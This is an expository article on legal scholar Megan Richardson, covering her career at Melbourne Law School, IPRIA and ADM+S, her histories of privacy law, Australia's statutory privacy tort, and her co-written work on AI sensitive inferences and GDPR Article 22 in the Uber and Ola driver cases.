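# Megan Richardson: career and work on privacy, personality rights and automated decisions

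## Career, offices and present position

Megan Richardson is a legal scholar who works on intellectual property (the law of inventions, designs, brands and creative works), privacy and personality rights. Richardson was a Professor of Law at Melbourne Law School, University of Melbourne, Australia, until February 2024 and is now an honorary professorial fellow there. Some of Richardson's later research concerns computer systems that make decisions about people, a subject Richardson also studied as a chief investigator at a national research centre.

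Several online biographies of Richardson are out of date. Her author page on Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research news site (*Professor Megan Richardson*), still lists the professorship and the research centre post as current. Her biography in the Australian magazine Inside Story (*Megan Richardson*) is probably even older, since the only book it mentions came out in 2017. The current sources are Melbourne Law School, which gives the date her professorship ended, and her University of Melbourne staff profile (*Prof Megan Richardson*), which lists her honorary fellowship.

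### Some legal vocabulary

Privacy means freedom from intrusion into private life or, in a wider sense, control over personal information. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share personal information. The two overlap but cover different problems. For example, someone who peers into a gym's changing room invades privacy even without recording anyone. A gym that keeps a former member's address and bank details for ten years without a reason has a data protection problem, even if nobody opens the file.

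Personality rights legally protect aspects of a person such as name, image, reputation and private life. Breach of confidence is a legal claim against someone who misuses information received in confidence, such as a friend who sells a secret to a newspaper or an employee who takes a secret recipe to a competitor. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. It includes the use of a system that only scores applicants for an official who then decides.

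### Education and university work

Richardson earned two bachelor's degrees at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, then master's degrees by coursework at Yale and in Brussels. The staff profile does not include the titles or years of these degrees, or the name of the Brussels institution. Neither the profile nor the law school's page includes the year Richardson joined the University of Melbourne.

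The profile's highlights include a 2023 thesis, *Patent Grip: The Marketplace Making of Patent Law's Subjects*, without naming its author. This is not evidence that Richardson wrote it. The University of Melbourne lists no doctorate among Richardson's degrees, and Richardson was already a professor when the thesis appeared. It is more likely that a student wrote it under Richardson's supervision, but this is a guess.

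The profile lists 138 scholarly works. Richardson continued to publish on intellectual property after she began writing books on the history of privacy and advising law reform bodies on privacy. A 2012 research grant funded work on how trade mark law portrays the consumer. The seventh edition of the textbook *Intellectual Property: Cases, Materials and Commentary* came out in 2024. Queen Mary University of London lists her co-authors as Sam Ricketson, Vicki Huang and Andrew Christie.

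### IPRIA and the media law centre

Christie was also the first director of the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia (IPRIA), which Richardson later ran. IP Australia, the government agency responsible for patents, trade marks and designs, started the institute in March 2002 and has given it significant funding. The institute is a research centre at the University of Melbourne. Melbourne Law School's *Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia* describes it as a joint undertaking of the law school, the business school and the Faculty of Business and Economics.

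IPRIA's brief reflects its business side. Its founders wanted organisations to treat intellectual property as a strategic question as well as a technical one, and they used the term broadly enough to include the management of knowledge and personnel. The institute supports public policy development and contributes to debate on innovation and economic growth. Richardson's profile lists a 2018 research contract on a related subject, a comparison of how intensively Australia and other countries register designs.

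The dates of the directorship rest on thin evidence, a Wikipedia article that survives in a copy on SurfDoc, *Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia*. It lists Christie as director from 2002 to 2008, Beth Webster from 2008 to 2014, Richardson and Kwanghui Lim as co-directors in 2015 and 2016, and Richardson as sole director from 2017. Richardson's biography at Inside Story, which dates from 2017 or later, is consistent with this because it describes Richardson as director, not co-director. Melbourne Law School's *IPRIA Staff* lists Rebecca Giblin as the current director but does not give the year of the handover.

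While director of IPRIA, Richardson was also co-director of the law school's Centre for Media and Communications Law (CMCL). The centre covered media and communications law and policy, including defamation, contempt of court and privacy. Its staff ran seminars and conferences, hosted visiting scholars, supervised research students and edited the quarterly *Media & Arts Law Review*. Melbourne Law School's *Centre for Media and Communications Law* names Jason Bosland as another co-director in a list of news items mostly from around 2016. No dates are published for either co-director's term.

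The CMCL and IPRIA shared a street address and a contact e-mail, and they held joint workshops, including one on recent developments in defamation and privacy. For Richardson, who worked on both intellectual property and privacy, the two offices were less separate than their names suggest.

The CMCL has since become the Media and Communications Law Research Network (MCLRN). It is hard to tell how much changed apart from the name. The network still edits the *Media & Arts Law Review*, holds public seminars, supports research visits and supervises students, and Melbourne Law School still calls it "the Centre" in places. The network's main pages include no date or reason for the new name. Bosland is now the sole director, according to Melbourne Law School's *Staff* page.

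### ADM+S

Richardson was a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national centre based at RMIT University in Melbourne. The ARC is the federal body that awards research grants. ADM+S aims to help bring about automated decision-making that is responsible, ethical and inclusive. Its *Annual Report 2025* defines responsible decision-making as taking account of social consequences, ethical decision-making as following clearly defined rules and principles, and inclusive decision-making as engaging the public and bringing broad social benefits. These aims would need a good deal of further work before a government department could check a system against them.

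The University of New South Wales gave examples of automated decision-making when it announced its part in the centre: social media platforms choosing which news articles a user sees, algorithms deciding when and where to invest money, and the robo-debt scheme of the Australian welfare agency Centrelink, which was meant to find people who had claimed too much.

The announcement put the centre's budget at A$71.1 million. The federal government was to provide A$31.8 million over seven years, and universities and partner organisations such as Google Australia, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo were to provide the other A$39.3 million in funding and in kind. The centre was therefore to receive less than A$71.1 million in cash. According to ADM+S's *2023 annual report*, in-kind contributions are mainly a share of the salaries of academics who work for the centre.

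According to the Australian Research Council's *Grant Award View* (2019), the council approved the federal grant of A$31,783,576 in November 2019 for the calendar years 2020 to 2026, then moved the term to run from 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. ADM+S began operations on 28 August 2020. QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* dates the official launch to 7 December 2021.

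ADM+S divided its early research into four programs: data, machines, institutions and people. Four focus areas cut across these programs: news and media, transport and mobility, social services, and health. A project could belong to more than one program and cover several areas. The people program, for example, studied how patients and health workers understand automated systems and fit them into everyday life.

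A chief investigator is a senior researcher named in an ARC grant as responsible for the research. At ADM+S the job could include running one of the centre's university branches, called nodes, or leading a program. Deborah Lupton of UNSW was to do both and to lead the health focus area. The 2023 annual report lists 20 chief investigators among 268 members, alongside 39 associate investigators and 68 affiliates.

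### The data harms project

Richardson's main project at the centre was "Assessing Prospective Harms (vs Benefits) associated with ADM", which was funded from 2020, according to Melbourne Law School. She led the project, working with Mark Andrejevic, Andy Roberts and Aitor Jiménez. It belonged mainly to the data program, whose researchers were asking how ideas of data ethics, data ownership and data rights would have to change for ADM to do more good and less harm.

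The team's own, narrower question was what harms might follow when people lose control over how others process data. The plan covered harms to individuals, groups and society, extending to "the entirety of the living world". The researchers would compare the possible harms and costs of automated data processing, from collection to retention and disclosure, with its possible benefits. They would also judge how serious the risk of each harm was, from nebulous to very significant, while allowing that outcomes may be uncertain and that some people may bear more of the harm than others. They would then consider remedies in law, social practice, business methods or technology.

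The project was mostly a series of eleven workshops between March and November of one year, organised by Richardson, Roberts and Jiménez. Researchers brought unfinished work and the others questioned it hard, to improve the articles, books and reports that would follow. ADM+S's *Assessing Prospective Harms (vs Benefits) associated with ADM* has the full programme. The workshops covered gendered harm, the risks remaining under the European Union's proposed AI Act, online advertising, harm to animals, children's privacy, welfare administration, news recommendation, humour as an online safety issue, and inaccurate data. Richardson chaired six of the sessions and spoke at another, in September, on trust norms and data rights.

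ADM+S credits the project with three journal articles. Jiménez and J. C. Oleson published "The Crimes of Digital Capitalism" in 2022, and Jiménez published a book with the same main title in 2025. In 2023, Christine Parker and Simon Coghlan published a framework for harms that AI may do to nonhuman animals, and Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández, Louisa Bartolo and Luke Troynar published an article on how platforms could deal better with harmful humour.

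Richardson is not an author of any of the three. Judging by their subjects, none is the general weighing of harms against benefits that the project's title suggests. The listed outputs also don't include the planned grading of risks, which would have been the hardest part. ADM+S calls the project a preliminary exercise, which seems fair. Its result was help with other people's work on particular harms.

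### When the chief investigator role ended

The role cannot have begun before the centre did, in August 2020, and Richardson's University of Melbourne profile lists the grant under 2020. A copy of the Wikipedia article *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* lists Richardson as a researcher at the centre as of 2021. The description of the workshops still uses "CI Richardson" (CI is short for chief investigator). It omits the year, but 2022 is the best guess, because one April session dealt with the proposed AI Act, which the European Commission published only in late April 2021, and a May session presented as "preliminary" a framework on animals that appeared as an article in 2023.

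Richardson was no longer a chief investigator by the time of the 2023 annual report, which lists Jake Goldenfein, Chris Leckie and Christine Parker as the University of Melbourne's chief investigators and Richardson among the affiliates. The list may show membership in 2023, when Richardson was still a professor, or when the report came out on 29 April 2024 (Nickels, 2024, *2023 ADM+S Annual Report released*), about two months after the professorship ended. Two articles from 2023 describe Richardson without the chief investigator title, which suggests the earlier date, though authors often shorten such notes. No exact date is on record, so the role ended sometime between the workshops and April 2024.

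The centre defines affiliates as people who collaborate with it. The 2025 annual report still lists Richardson as one, but ADM+S's *Affiliates* page does not. The page looks newer than the report because it lists Kieran Hegarty as an affiliate at Deakin University, while the report lists Hegarty as a research fellow at RMIT. Richardson's affiliation may have lapsed, or the page may omit her by mistake. Her honorary fellowship at Melbourne Law School is the only present post that does not depend on whether the affiliation has lapsed.

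## Historical and doctrinal work: from intellectual property to privacy

Richardson's books deal first with the history of intellectual property and later with the history of privacy, two subjects that share many court cases. In nineteenth-century England, people who wanted to keep a letter, a drawing or a photograph private usually had to sue as owners of property or as victims of a breach of confidence, because the courts did not treat invasion of privacy as a wrong of its own. Much of Richardson's historical work is about how privacy grew out of these older claims.

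Richardson began moving from intellectual property to privacy before 2012, although the dates of her books suggest that the change came between 2012 and 2017. She was advising law reform bodies on privacy from 2006, and at about that time she published a chapter on celebrity privacy with Lesley Hitchens.

### Prince Albert's etchings

In *Celebrity privacy and benefits of simple history*, Richardson and Hitchens argued that privacy had long included a choice about what to reveal, and they used *Prince Albert v Strange* (1849) to show it. They started from the case of the actors Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones, who sold the magazine OK! the right to publish pictures of their wedding, then complained of an invasion of privacy when its rival Hello! published pictures taken secretly. The couple plainly did not want to be left alone, so a sceptic could conclude that "privacy" had become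 a euphemism for the right to sell publicity.

Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings of their children and home life and given them to a printer for a few private copies. One of the printer's employees passed copies to a journalist, who passed them to William Strange for a public exhibition. Strange dropped the exhibition once it was clear the royal family would not agree, but he still wanted to sell the catalogue and recover his costs. He argued that a catalogue only describes etchings and does not copy them.

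The courts stopped Strange anyway. The etchings were unpublished, and the author of an unpublished work had the right to decide whether to publish it. Strange had also obtained his information through a breach of confidence, and the sixpenny catalogue falsely implied royal approval by promising each buyer a facsimile of a royal autograph "by permission".

Richardson and Hitchens thought the confidence ground the most interesting. Confidence could protect a person's decision to publish nothing simply because it was their own, whereas property law rewarded people for making things an audience might enjoy. Richardson and Hitchens linked this to John Stuart Mill's argument that society gains when individuals run their own lives. On that view, privacy is one freedom among several, and a celebrity can sell some pictures and keep the rest private. They contrasted this view with a continental European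 one, associated with Immanuel Kant, in which privacy is part of human dignity and dignity is an end in itself.

However, Mill published *On Liberty* ten years after the 1849 case. Richardson and Hitchens acknowledged that the judges never explained why personal choice over private matters deserved respect. They found earlier traces of the idea in David Hume and Adam Smith, but Mill's theory justifies the ruling better than it explains it.

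Richardson and Hitchens also counted how often judges used the word "privacy". The Lord Chancellor used it once in his 1849 judgment, while two New Zealand judges used it 259 times in a celebrity case of 2004. Richardson and Hitchens warned that the counts include passages where judges only report what others said. Modern judgments also tend to be much longer, so the figures are better evidence of a change in vocabulary than of a change in values.

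### Fashioning Intellectual Property (2012)

In *Fashioning Intellectual Property* (2012), Richardson and Julian Thomas, who later directed ADM+S, examine how intellectual property law developed alongside the press, advertising and the great exhibitions between 1789 and 1918. They argue that the law and the press shaped each other. Steam printing, cheap paper, railways and the telegraph created a mass readership. Writers then wanted laws that let them control the market for their work, and many could argue for such laws in newspapers and journals.

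In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, writers thought the patent system dysfunctional and elitist, and compared it with the international exhibitions, which seemed open to talent from anywhere. Later they supported the patent reforms of the 1880s. They wrote less about the new register of trade marks, and Richardson and Thomas suspected that newspapers depended too much on advertisers to debate it freely. That may be right, but the lack of comment is weak evidence for it, since editors may just have found trade marks dull.

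The part of the book that leads to privacy is the first, which covers the quarrel between established authors and "Grub Street", the nickname for London's hack writers and pirate publishers, who printed other people's letters and life stories without permission. Authors first objected that this was improper, then claimed a property right, and by the Victorian period a right to privacy. Readers treated a writer's work as a guide to the writer's life, so controlling the work gave an author some control over his public image. Ideas about free speech, including Mill's, weighed against these claims.

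Richardson and Thomas disagreed with historians who think intellectual property law was a complete, modern system by the early twentieth century. They saw a loose collection of strategies that people kept adapting and that never quite fitted together. Besides cases and statutes, they read newspapers, magazines and biographies. They admit in their bibliography that their choice of sources was personal and even "fortuitous". A different selection of newspapers might have given a different impression of public debate, which is the book's subject.

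Smartt (2012), reviewing the book in the *Entertainment Law Review*, praised its archive work and the human background it gives to well-known cases, but did less to test its thesis.

### The Right to Privacy (2017)

Histories of the right to privacy often start with an 1890 article by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. In *The Right to Privacy: Origins and Influence of a Nineteenth-Century Idea* (2017), Richardson starts in Georgian England and goes on to France under Napoleon III, Germany before its civil code of 1896, and the United States around 1900. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Privacy Security Academy, the book argues that privacy was already an important legal concept in several countries by the end of the nineteenth century, and that this later helped make it a universal human right.

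Christine Talbot's *Review of Right to Privacy* (2019), written for the Society for US Intellectual History, traced the argument through its cases. In English disputes of 1817 and 1818 over poems and letters, judges used property rights to protect secrets. One upheld a mother's rights in letters to her estranged son, who was threatening to publish them. The 1849 case over the royal etchings extended this protection to home life. French courts then gave people rights in photographs of themselves. Those who sued included the novelist Alexandre Dumas, who had been photographed in his shirtsleeves with an American actress. The British press covered the French cases closely and sympathised with the plaintiffs.

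Warren and Brandeis, who come late in this story, argued for a right to privacy that did not depend on property. Their ideas eventually did better in Europe than in the United States, where freedom of expression often prevailed. Richardson closes by calling for the late nineteenth-century idea to be revived, including a right to "interiority, intimacy and self-fashioning", where self-fashioning means deciding what kind of person to be.

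Talbot objects that Richardson says too little about the connection between the private home and the private self. Nineteenth-century thinkers such as Mill and Ralph Waldo Emerson valued self-fashioning, and the home was where people could try out opinions and ways of living without an audience. The book has a whole chapter on self-fashioning, *Creative Self-fashioning* (Richardson, 2017), but the missing link to the home seems a serious gap. The etchings case protected a household, while Warren and Brandeis wanted to protect a personality. Without an account of why people needed a private home to develop a personality, the book does not fully explain why the law changed.

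The book praises Warren and Brandeis, but its ending is close in argument to the chapter with Hitchens. A right to fashion oneself fits Mill's idea of individual development at least as well as it fits a theory of inviolable dignity.

### A worked example: Pollard v Photographic Company

Richardson also wrote the opening chapter of *Landmark Cases in Privacy Law* (2023), edited by Wragg and Coe. The chapter is about *Pollard v Photographic Company* (1888), a small dispute involving copyright, confidence and privacy.

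A Mrs Pollard had her photograph taken by Jacques Max, who traded in Rochester, England, as the Photographic Company. Max later offered copies for sale as a Christmas card. According to *A Photographic Case* (1889), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Temuka Leader, Mr Justice North said the question was whether a photographer hired by a customer could print copies for himself and sell them without the customer's permission. North decided that the photographer could not. Neither side had given evidence of what they said to each other, so North presumed an ordinary transaction and found in it an unspoken agreement that all prints from the negative were for the customer. He granted a permanent injunction and ordered Max to pay the costs.

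Under an 1862 statute, the customer normally owned the copyright in a commissioned portrait, and North held that Mrs Pollard's side owned the copyright in this one. But owners could sue under the statute only after registering their copyright, and nobody had registered this one. North therefore relied on breach of contract and breach of confidence. Max had the negative only because Mrs Pollard had sat for him, and he had used it for something she never agreed to. Privacy was not a claim in the case, although most people would probably now say she had lost her privacy.

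Mrs Pollard won because she had been a customer. Under this reasoning, a passer-by photographed in the street might have had no claim. Warren and Brandeis, in *The Right to Privacy* (1890), reported that North asked Pollard's counsel whether someone who took a photograph "on the sly" could exhibit it. Counsel answered that there would then be no trust, and nothing to support a contract. The other side argued that people have no property in their own features.

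Warren and Brandeis thought this unacceptable now that cameras could catch people unawares. They argued that the courts were already protecting something wider than property. If a man wrote in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day, a court would stop a stranger from publishing that fact, even in different words. The fact has no literary value, so the law must be protecting the man's private life. They concluded that there was a general right to privacy, enforceable against strangers as well as photographers and friends.

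Warren and Brandeis also set limits on the right to privacy. One is that a person loses the right in a fact by publishing it or agreeing to its publication. This may conflict with Richardson's work on celebrities, in which she and Hitchens defended people who publish some facts about an event and want to control the rest. The two positions are compatible if each photograph counts as a separate disclosure, but not if selling the story of a wedding makes the wedding public.

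English judges continued to protect privacy through the duty of confidence, which they gradually widened. In *Argyll (Duchess) v. Argyll (Duke)* (1967), which concerned marital secrets intended for a Sunday newspaper, the court applied *Pollard* and held that a duty of confidence could exist without any property right or ordinary contract. Protection against covert photography took much longer. As Richardson and Hitchens noted, Britain's highest court confirmed only in 2004, in *Campbell v MGN*, that obtaining private information wrongfully could itself create the duty. The model Naomi Campbell brought the case after the *Mirror* published details of her treatment for drug addiction with covert photographs.

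### Data protection and the "lost years"

By 2012 Richardson was also working on data protection. *Is data protection the new privacy?*, most of which she wrote on research leave in London late that year, compares developments in the European Union with the use of data protection law in common law countries, where judges have made much of the law. The title's question arises because data protection can do much that privacy law does, and sometimes more. Mrs Pollard had to prove a broken agreement, whereas a data protection rule can apply to a photographer's files even if no agreement was broken and nothing in them is secret.

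Richardson later used "privacy" in both a traditional sense and an extended one that includes data protection, and distinguished the two in *The Right to Privacy and the Australian Constitution* (2021). Between her two histories of privacy, she published a general guide to the field, *Advanced Introduction to Privacy Law* (2020).

Richardson (2023) then looked for the origins of data protection in a period before data protection statutes existed, in *The Right to Privacy 1914–1948: The Lost Years*. The 55-page book has case studies on privacy, data protection and the right to be forgotten (a right to have old personal information removed, for example from search results). One chapter is called "Asking for Data Rights in The Castle", after Franz Kafka's novel about a man who cannot get a clear answer from officials about his own position.

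Richardson argues that many of the most interesting modern thinkers of these years were dead or marginalised by 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their ideas about how privacy should adapt to modern life therefore had little influence on its drafting, though those ideas anticipated some present-day thinking. Her 2017 account presented the Declaration as a success for the nineteenth-century idea of privacy, and here she also sees it as a missed opportunity.

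The first part of the argument, that modernist writers worried about files and officials, is easy to believe, and Kafka certainly did. It is harder to show that the Declaration would have been different if such people had lived or had more influence. That would require evidence from the drafting itself, including whether anyone proposed their ideas and why the others refused. The argument also risks reading later law back into earlier books, since Kafka died in 1924 and the first data protection statute, in the German state of Hesse, dates from 1970.

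### Law reform and the Australian privacy tort

Richardson's 2021 article began as a talk at the end of 2020. She said the year had made it abundantly clear that Australians have no constitutional right to privacy, in either the traditional or the extended sense. She found this ironic because the High Court, Australia's highest court, has held that the same Constitution contains an implied freedom of political communication. As a result, people can challenge a privacy statute for restricting political speech too much, but they cannot challenge a surveillance statute simply for invading privacy. Legal protection for privacy in Australia must therefore come from parliaments or the gradual development of judge-made law.

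According to Melbourne Law School, Richardson advised three law reform inquiries on privacy. She was among the scholars the Australian Law Reform Commission brought together to explore the meaning of "privacy" for its 2006–08 inquiry. From 2006 to 2009 she sat on the international advisory panel for the New South Wales Law Reform Commission's review of invasion of privacy. She then joined the advisory committee for the Australian commission's inquiry into serious invasions of privacy in the digital era, which reported in 2014. The proposals below are the commissions' own, since advisers do not write the recommendations.

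All three inquiries recommended that people should be able to sue for invasion of privacy under a statute. They differed on how hard this should be:

- The Australian commission's 2008 report, *For Your Information*, would have covered serious invasions that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.
- The New South Wales commission's 2009 report proposed a broader test. A court would ask what privacy the person was reasonably entitled to expect, taking account of the public interest.
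- The Australian commission's 2014 report proposed a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) with two forms, intrusion upon seclusion and misuse of private information. The invasion had to be serious, and either intentional or reckless.

As a fallback in the 2014 report, if parliament did not create the tort, the commission wanted courts to be able to compensate people for emotional distress when a breach of confidence seriously invaded their privacy. Breach of confidence was the older claim that had helped Prince Albert and Mrs Pollard.

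The federal parliament finally created a tort in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. The tort came into force on 10 June 2025 and closely follows the 2014 design. The plaintiff must show an intrusion or a misuse of information, a reasonable expectation of privacy, a serious invasion, and intention or recklessness. The public interest in privacy must also outweigh any competing public interest, such as freedom of expression. The Act exempts journalists who are bound by professional standards.

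The new tort closes the gap that worried Mr Justice North, because a plaintiff no longer needs a contract or a relationship of trust. A person who secretly photographs a stranger undressing and sells the pictures could be liable to the stranger directly. But if a studio loses a customer's portraits by mistake, the customer has no claim under this tort unless the studio was at least reckless. Normann Witzleb, a privacy scholar who has often written with Richardson, argued before the Act passed that negligence should be enough, but Parliament chose the narrower rule.

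### Recent work on media and intellectual property

Richardson kept working on intellectual property throughout this period. In 2017, the year of her first history of privacy, she and Sam Ricketson published an edited *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property in Media and Entertainment*. The new edition of their casebook followed in 2024, after the book on the lost years. The University of Melbourne also lists a 2022 article on blockchain and fashion and a 2023 chapter on the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name or image.

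Richardson also still writes about breach of confidence. The law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where Witzleb works, lists a 2026 article by Witzleb, Richardson and Michael Rivette on the legacy of *Campbell v MGN* in Australian privacy law.

*Research Handbook on Privacy and Confidentiality in Media Law* (Witzleb, Richardson and Clifford, 2026) brings together work on subjects such as non-disclosure agreements and data protection claims against the media. Its main theme is that privacy, confidentiality and data protection influence media law more than ever before. The book may not have come out yet. The bookseller Wordery gave a publication date of 28 September 2026 but listed it as unavailable, and Witzleb's staff page still lists it as forthcoming.

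## Legal arguments about AI inferences and automated decisions

Richardson's main legal arguments about AI are in two co-written pieces. A 2022 chapter with Damian Clifford and Normann Witzleb covers what computer systems can infer about people from their data. A 2023 article with Clifford, Jake Goldenfein and Aitor Jiménez covers what such systems may decide, and who should have a say in those decisions. The article deals mainly with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR).

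### Sensitive inferences

Many data protection laws have stricter rules for some kinds of data. In the GDPR, these include data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may process such data only if it meets one of a fixed list of conditions, such as explicit consent. The usual justification is that exposure can harm people. An employer who learns that an applicant belongs to a union or has a chronic illness can reject the applicant and give some other reason.

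Countries differ on which data they class as sensitive. Australia's Privacy Act includes criminal records, while the GDPR deals with convictions in a separate article. China's 2021 data protection law includes financial accounts and a person's movements. *Smart inference-driven risks* (2025), a comparison of the GDPR with Egypt's data protection law, notes that some jurisdictions do not recognise sensitive data and inferences.

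In *Artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences*, Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb examine why the law singles out some data and why the categories vary. They then discuss sensitive inferences, which are conclusions drawn from ordinary data about protected matters such as health or political opinion. Machine learning can produce these from data that look harmless, including metadata such as the time and length of a phone call. According to the abstract published by CUHK Law, this blurs the line between ordinary and sensitive data and raises new questions for policymakers.

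For example, suppose a social media user never states a political view but opens some articles and skips others. A recommendation system trained only to predict the next click may learn to distinguish left-wing from right-wing users, because that improves its predictions. Tech Policy Press' *Are AI systems incompatible with data privacy* describes recent evidence that such systems do learn political opinions without being explicitly trained to. The platform may hold no field labelled "political opinion", yet its software treats the user as if it did. If this counts as processing political data, many recommendation systems need explicit consent or another special justification, but if it doesn't, platforms can easily avoid the stricter rules for such data.

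In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice interpreted the stricter rules broadly. Lithuanian law required some officials to publish declarations that named their partners, and the court held that the rules applied because a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation. Any reader could draw that inference, so it is harder to say whether the rules also cover a statistical guess that may be wrong and that nobody ever writes down.

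Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, had already proposed a remedy that depends less on categories. An organisation would have to justify a high-risk inference in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. This would work well for a lender that infers unreliability from shopping habits, but less well for the recommendation system, whose operator may not know what the system has inferred.

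Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, oppose some people's more drastic view that if AI can infer "everything from everything", a law built on categories of data cannot work at all. The premise that AI can infer this much does seem too strong, because a weak guess about someone's religion from grocery receipts is not knowledge, though it can still do harm if an employer acts on it.

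### How Article 22 works

Article 22 of the GDPR deals with decisions based solely on automated processing and restricts the use of sensitive data in them, so what counts as sensitive affects which decisions a company may automate. In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues use Article 22 as the basis for a wider right of affected people to take part in decisions about automated systems.

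Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a program that refuses a loan with no human involved. The right does not cover a program that changes the colour of the lender's website for each visitor, because the change has no significant effect.

Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are wide. For example, a platform can often argue that its contract with a worker requires automation.

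Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Clifford and his co-authors consider these safeguards the centre of the right, because a company cannot remove them through its terms of service. For example, a delivery platform may be able to automate its penalties, but it can't make riders give up their right to challenge one before a human. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, without which the person would mostly have to guess at grounds for a challenge.

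### From works councils to social dialogue

The article places Article 22 in a history of workers' participation. Germany's Weimar Constitution of 1919 provided for works councils, elected bodies that represent workers inside a firm. A 1920 law gave the councils a role in regulating working conditions and in hiring and dismissal. Other western European countries adopted similar councils after 1945. In 1989 a non-binding European charter called for workers to be informed, consulted and involved, including when new technology would change their work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000 included a right to data protection and a workers' right to information and consultation.

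Clifford and colleagues see Article 22 as part of this tradition because it also gives people a voice in decisions that mechanised systems would otherwise make without them. Data protection rights do not depend on employment status, so self-employed drivers can use them too, which matters because platforms commonly deny that their drivers are employees.

This history is suggestive but not conclusive. Article 22 has a much more direct predecessor in a French data protection law of 1978, which banned decisions appraising human conduct if they rested solely on automated profiling. The paper cites that law but offers no evidence that the drafters of Article 22 had works councils in mind. In practice, a works council can also discuss a system before the firm introduces it, while Article 22(3) lets an individual object to a single decision. Moving from an individual hearing to social dialogue is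 the paper's own proposal, and it needs more support than a shared origin.

Clifford and his co-authors find some of that support in how drivers have used the law. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to bring claims for them, and Article 88 allows collective agreements on employees' data. Unions and other groups can therefore help workers use rights that formally belong to individuals.

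### The Ola and Uber cases of March 2021

The main test came in Amsterdam, where mostly British drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that collects platform data for collective bargaining. In two of the three cases, the drivers wanted data to show that algorithms managed them closely enough to make them employees. In the third, they contested Uber's closure of their accounts.

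Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, set out how the district court treated each system:

| System | Within Article 22? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching of drivers and passengers | No | The drivers had not shown a legal or significant effect |
| Uber's deactivation of accounts for suspected fraud | No | A human team made the decision |
| Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection and ride assignment | No | The drivers had not proved a legal or significant effect |
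| Ola's penalties and deductions for invalid rides | Yes | A computer alone cut payments due under the drivers' contracts |

Ola had to explain the main criteria behind its penalties and the role of each. Gellert and his co-authors believed no European court had recognised such a right to an explanation before.

The outcome of the deactivation case depended on the word "solely". Losing the account plainly mattered to a driver, but Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a risk team then decided. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil procedure treats undisputed statements as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and also rejected the drivers' claim to an explanation.

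Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that the union and Worker Info Exchange complained that drivers had to prove automation was used before they could demand transparency about it. This was difficult for the drivers because the company held the evidence they needed.

### Does Article 22 need rewriting?

In 2021, the legal scholars Paul de Hert and Guillermo Lazcoz proposed replacing "solely" with a test of whether a decision lacked meaningful human intervention. They also wanted the safeguards of Article 22(3) to apply generally, not just under the exceptions, and to include a justification of the decision. Clifford and colleagues agreed that this would be clearer, but thought the existing text already secured meaningful human intervention as long as courts did not read "solely" too literally.

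European regulators' guidance supports them. According to extracts collected in Adams-Prassl's *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's rulings of 4 April 2023 are better evidence. Uber again relied on its risk team, but the court found that Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the result. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

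The court also took a wider view of which effects count as significant. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* lists ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores among the practices that now met the test for automated decision-making. These rulings would have strengthened the article, which came out in June 2023 but discusses only the 2021 decisions.

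The authors were right that the text could protect the drivers. De Hert and Lazcoz still have a point, because two courts applied the same words to the same deactivations and reached opposite results for three of the drivers. Clearer wording might have spared those drivers two years of litigation, but someone would still have had to prove what the risk team did.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not obeyed the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

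### Groups, regulators and the 2026 fine

The appeals only partly support the claim that Article 22 can serve groups. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the litigation as a prime example of workers using data rights strategically, and the drivers could hardly have brought it without the union and Worker Info Exchange. But the right itself remained individual. The court looked at each driver's treatment separately, and one interview was enough to defeat one claim.

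In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

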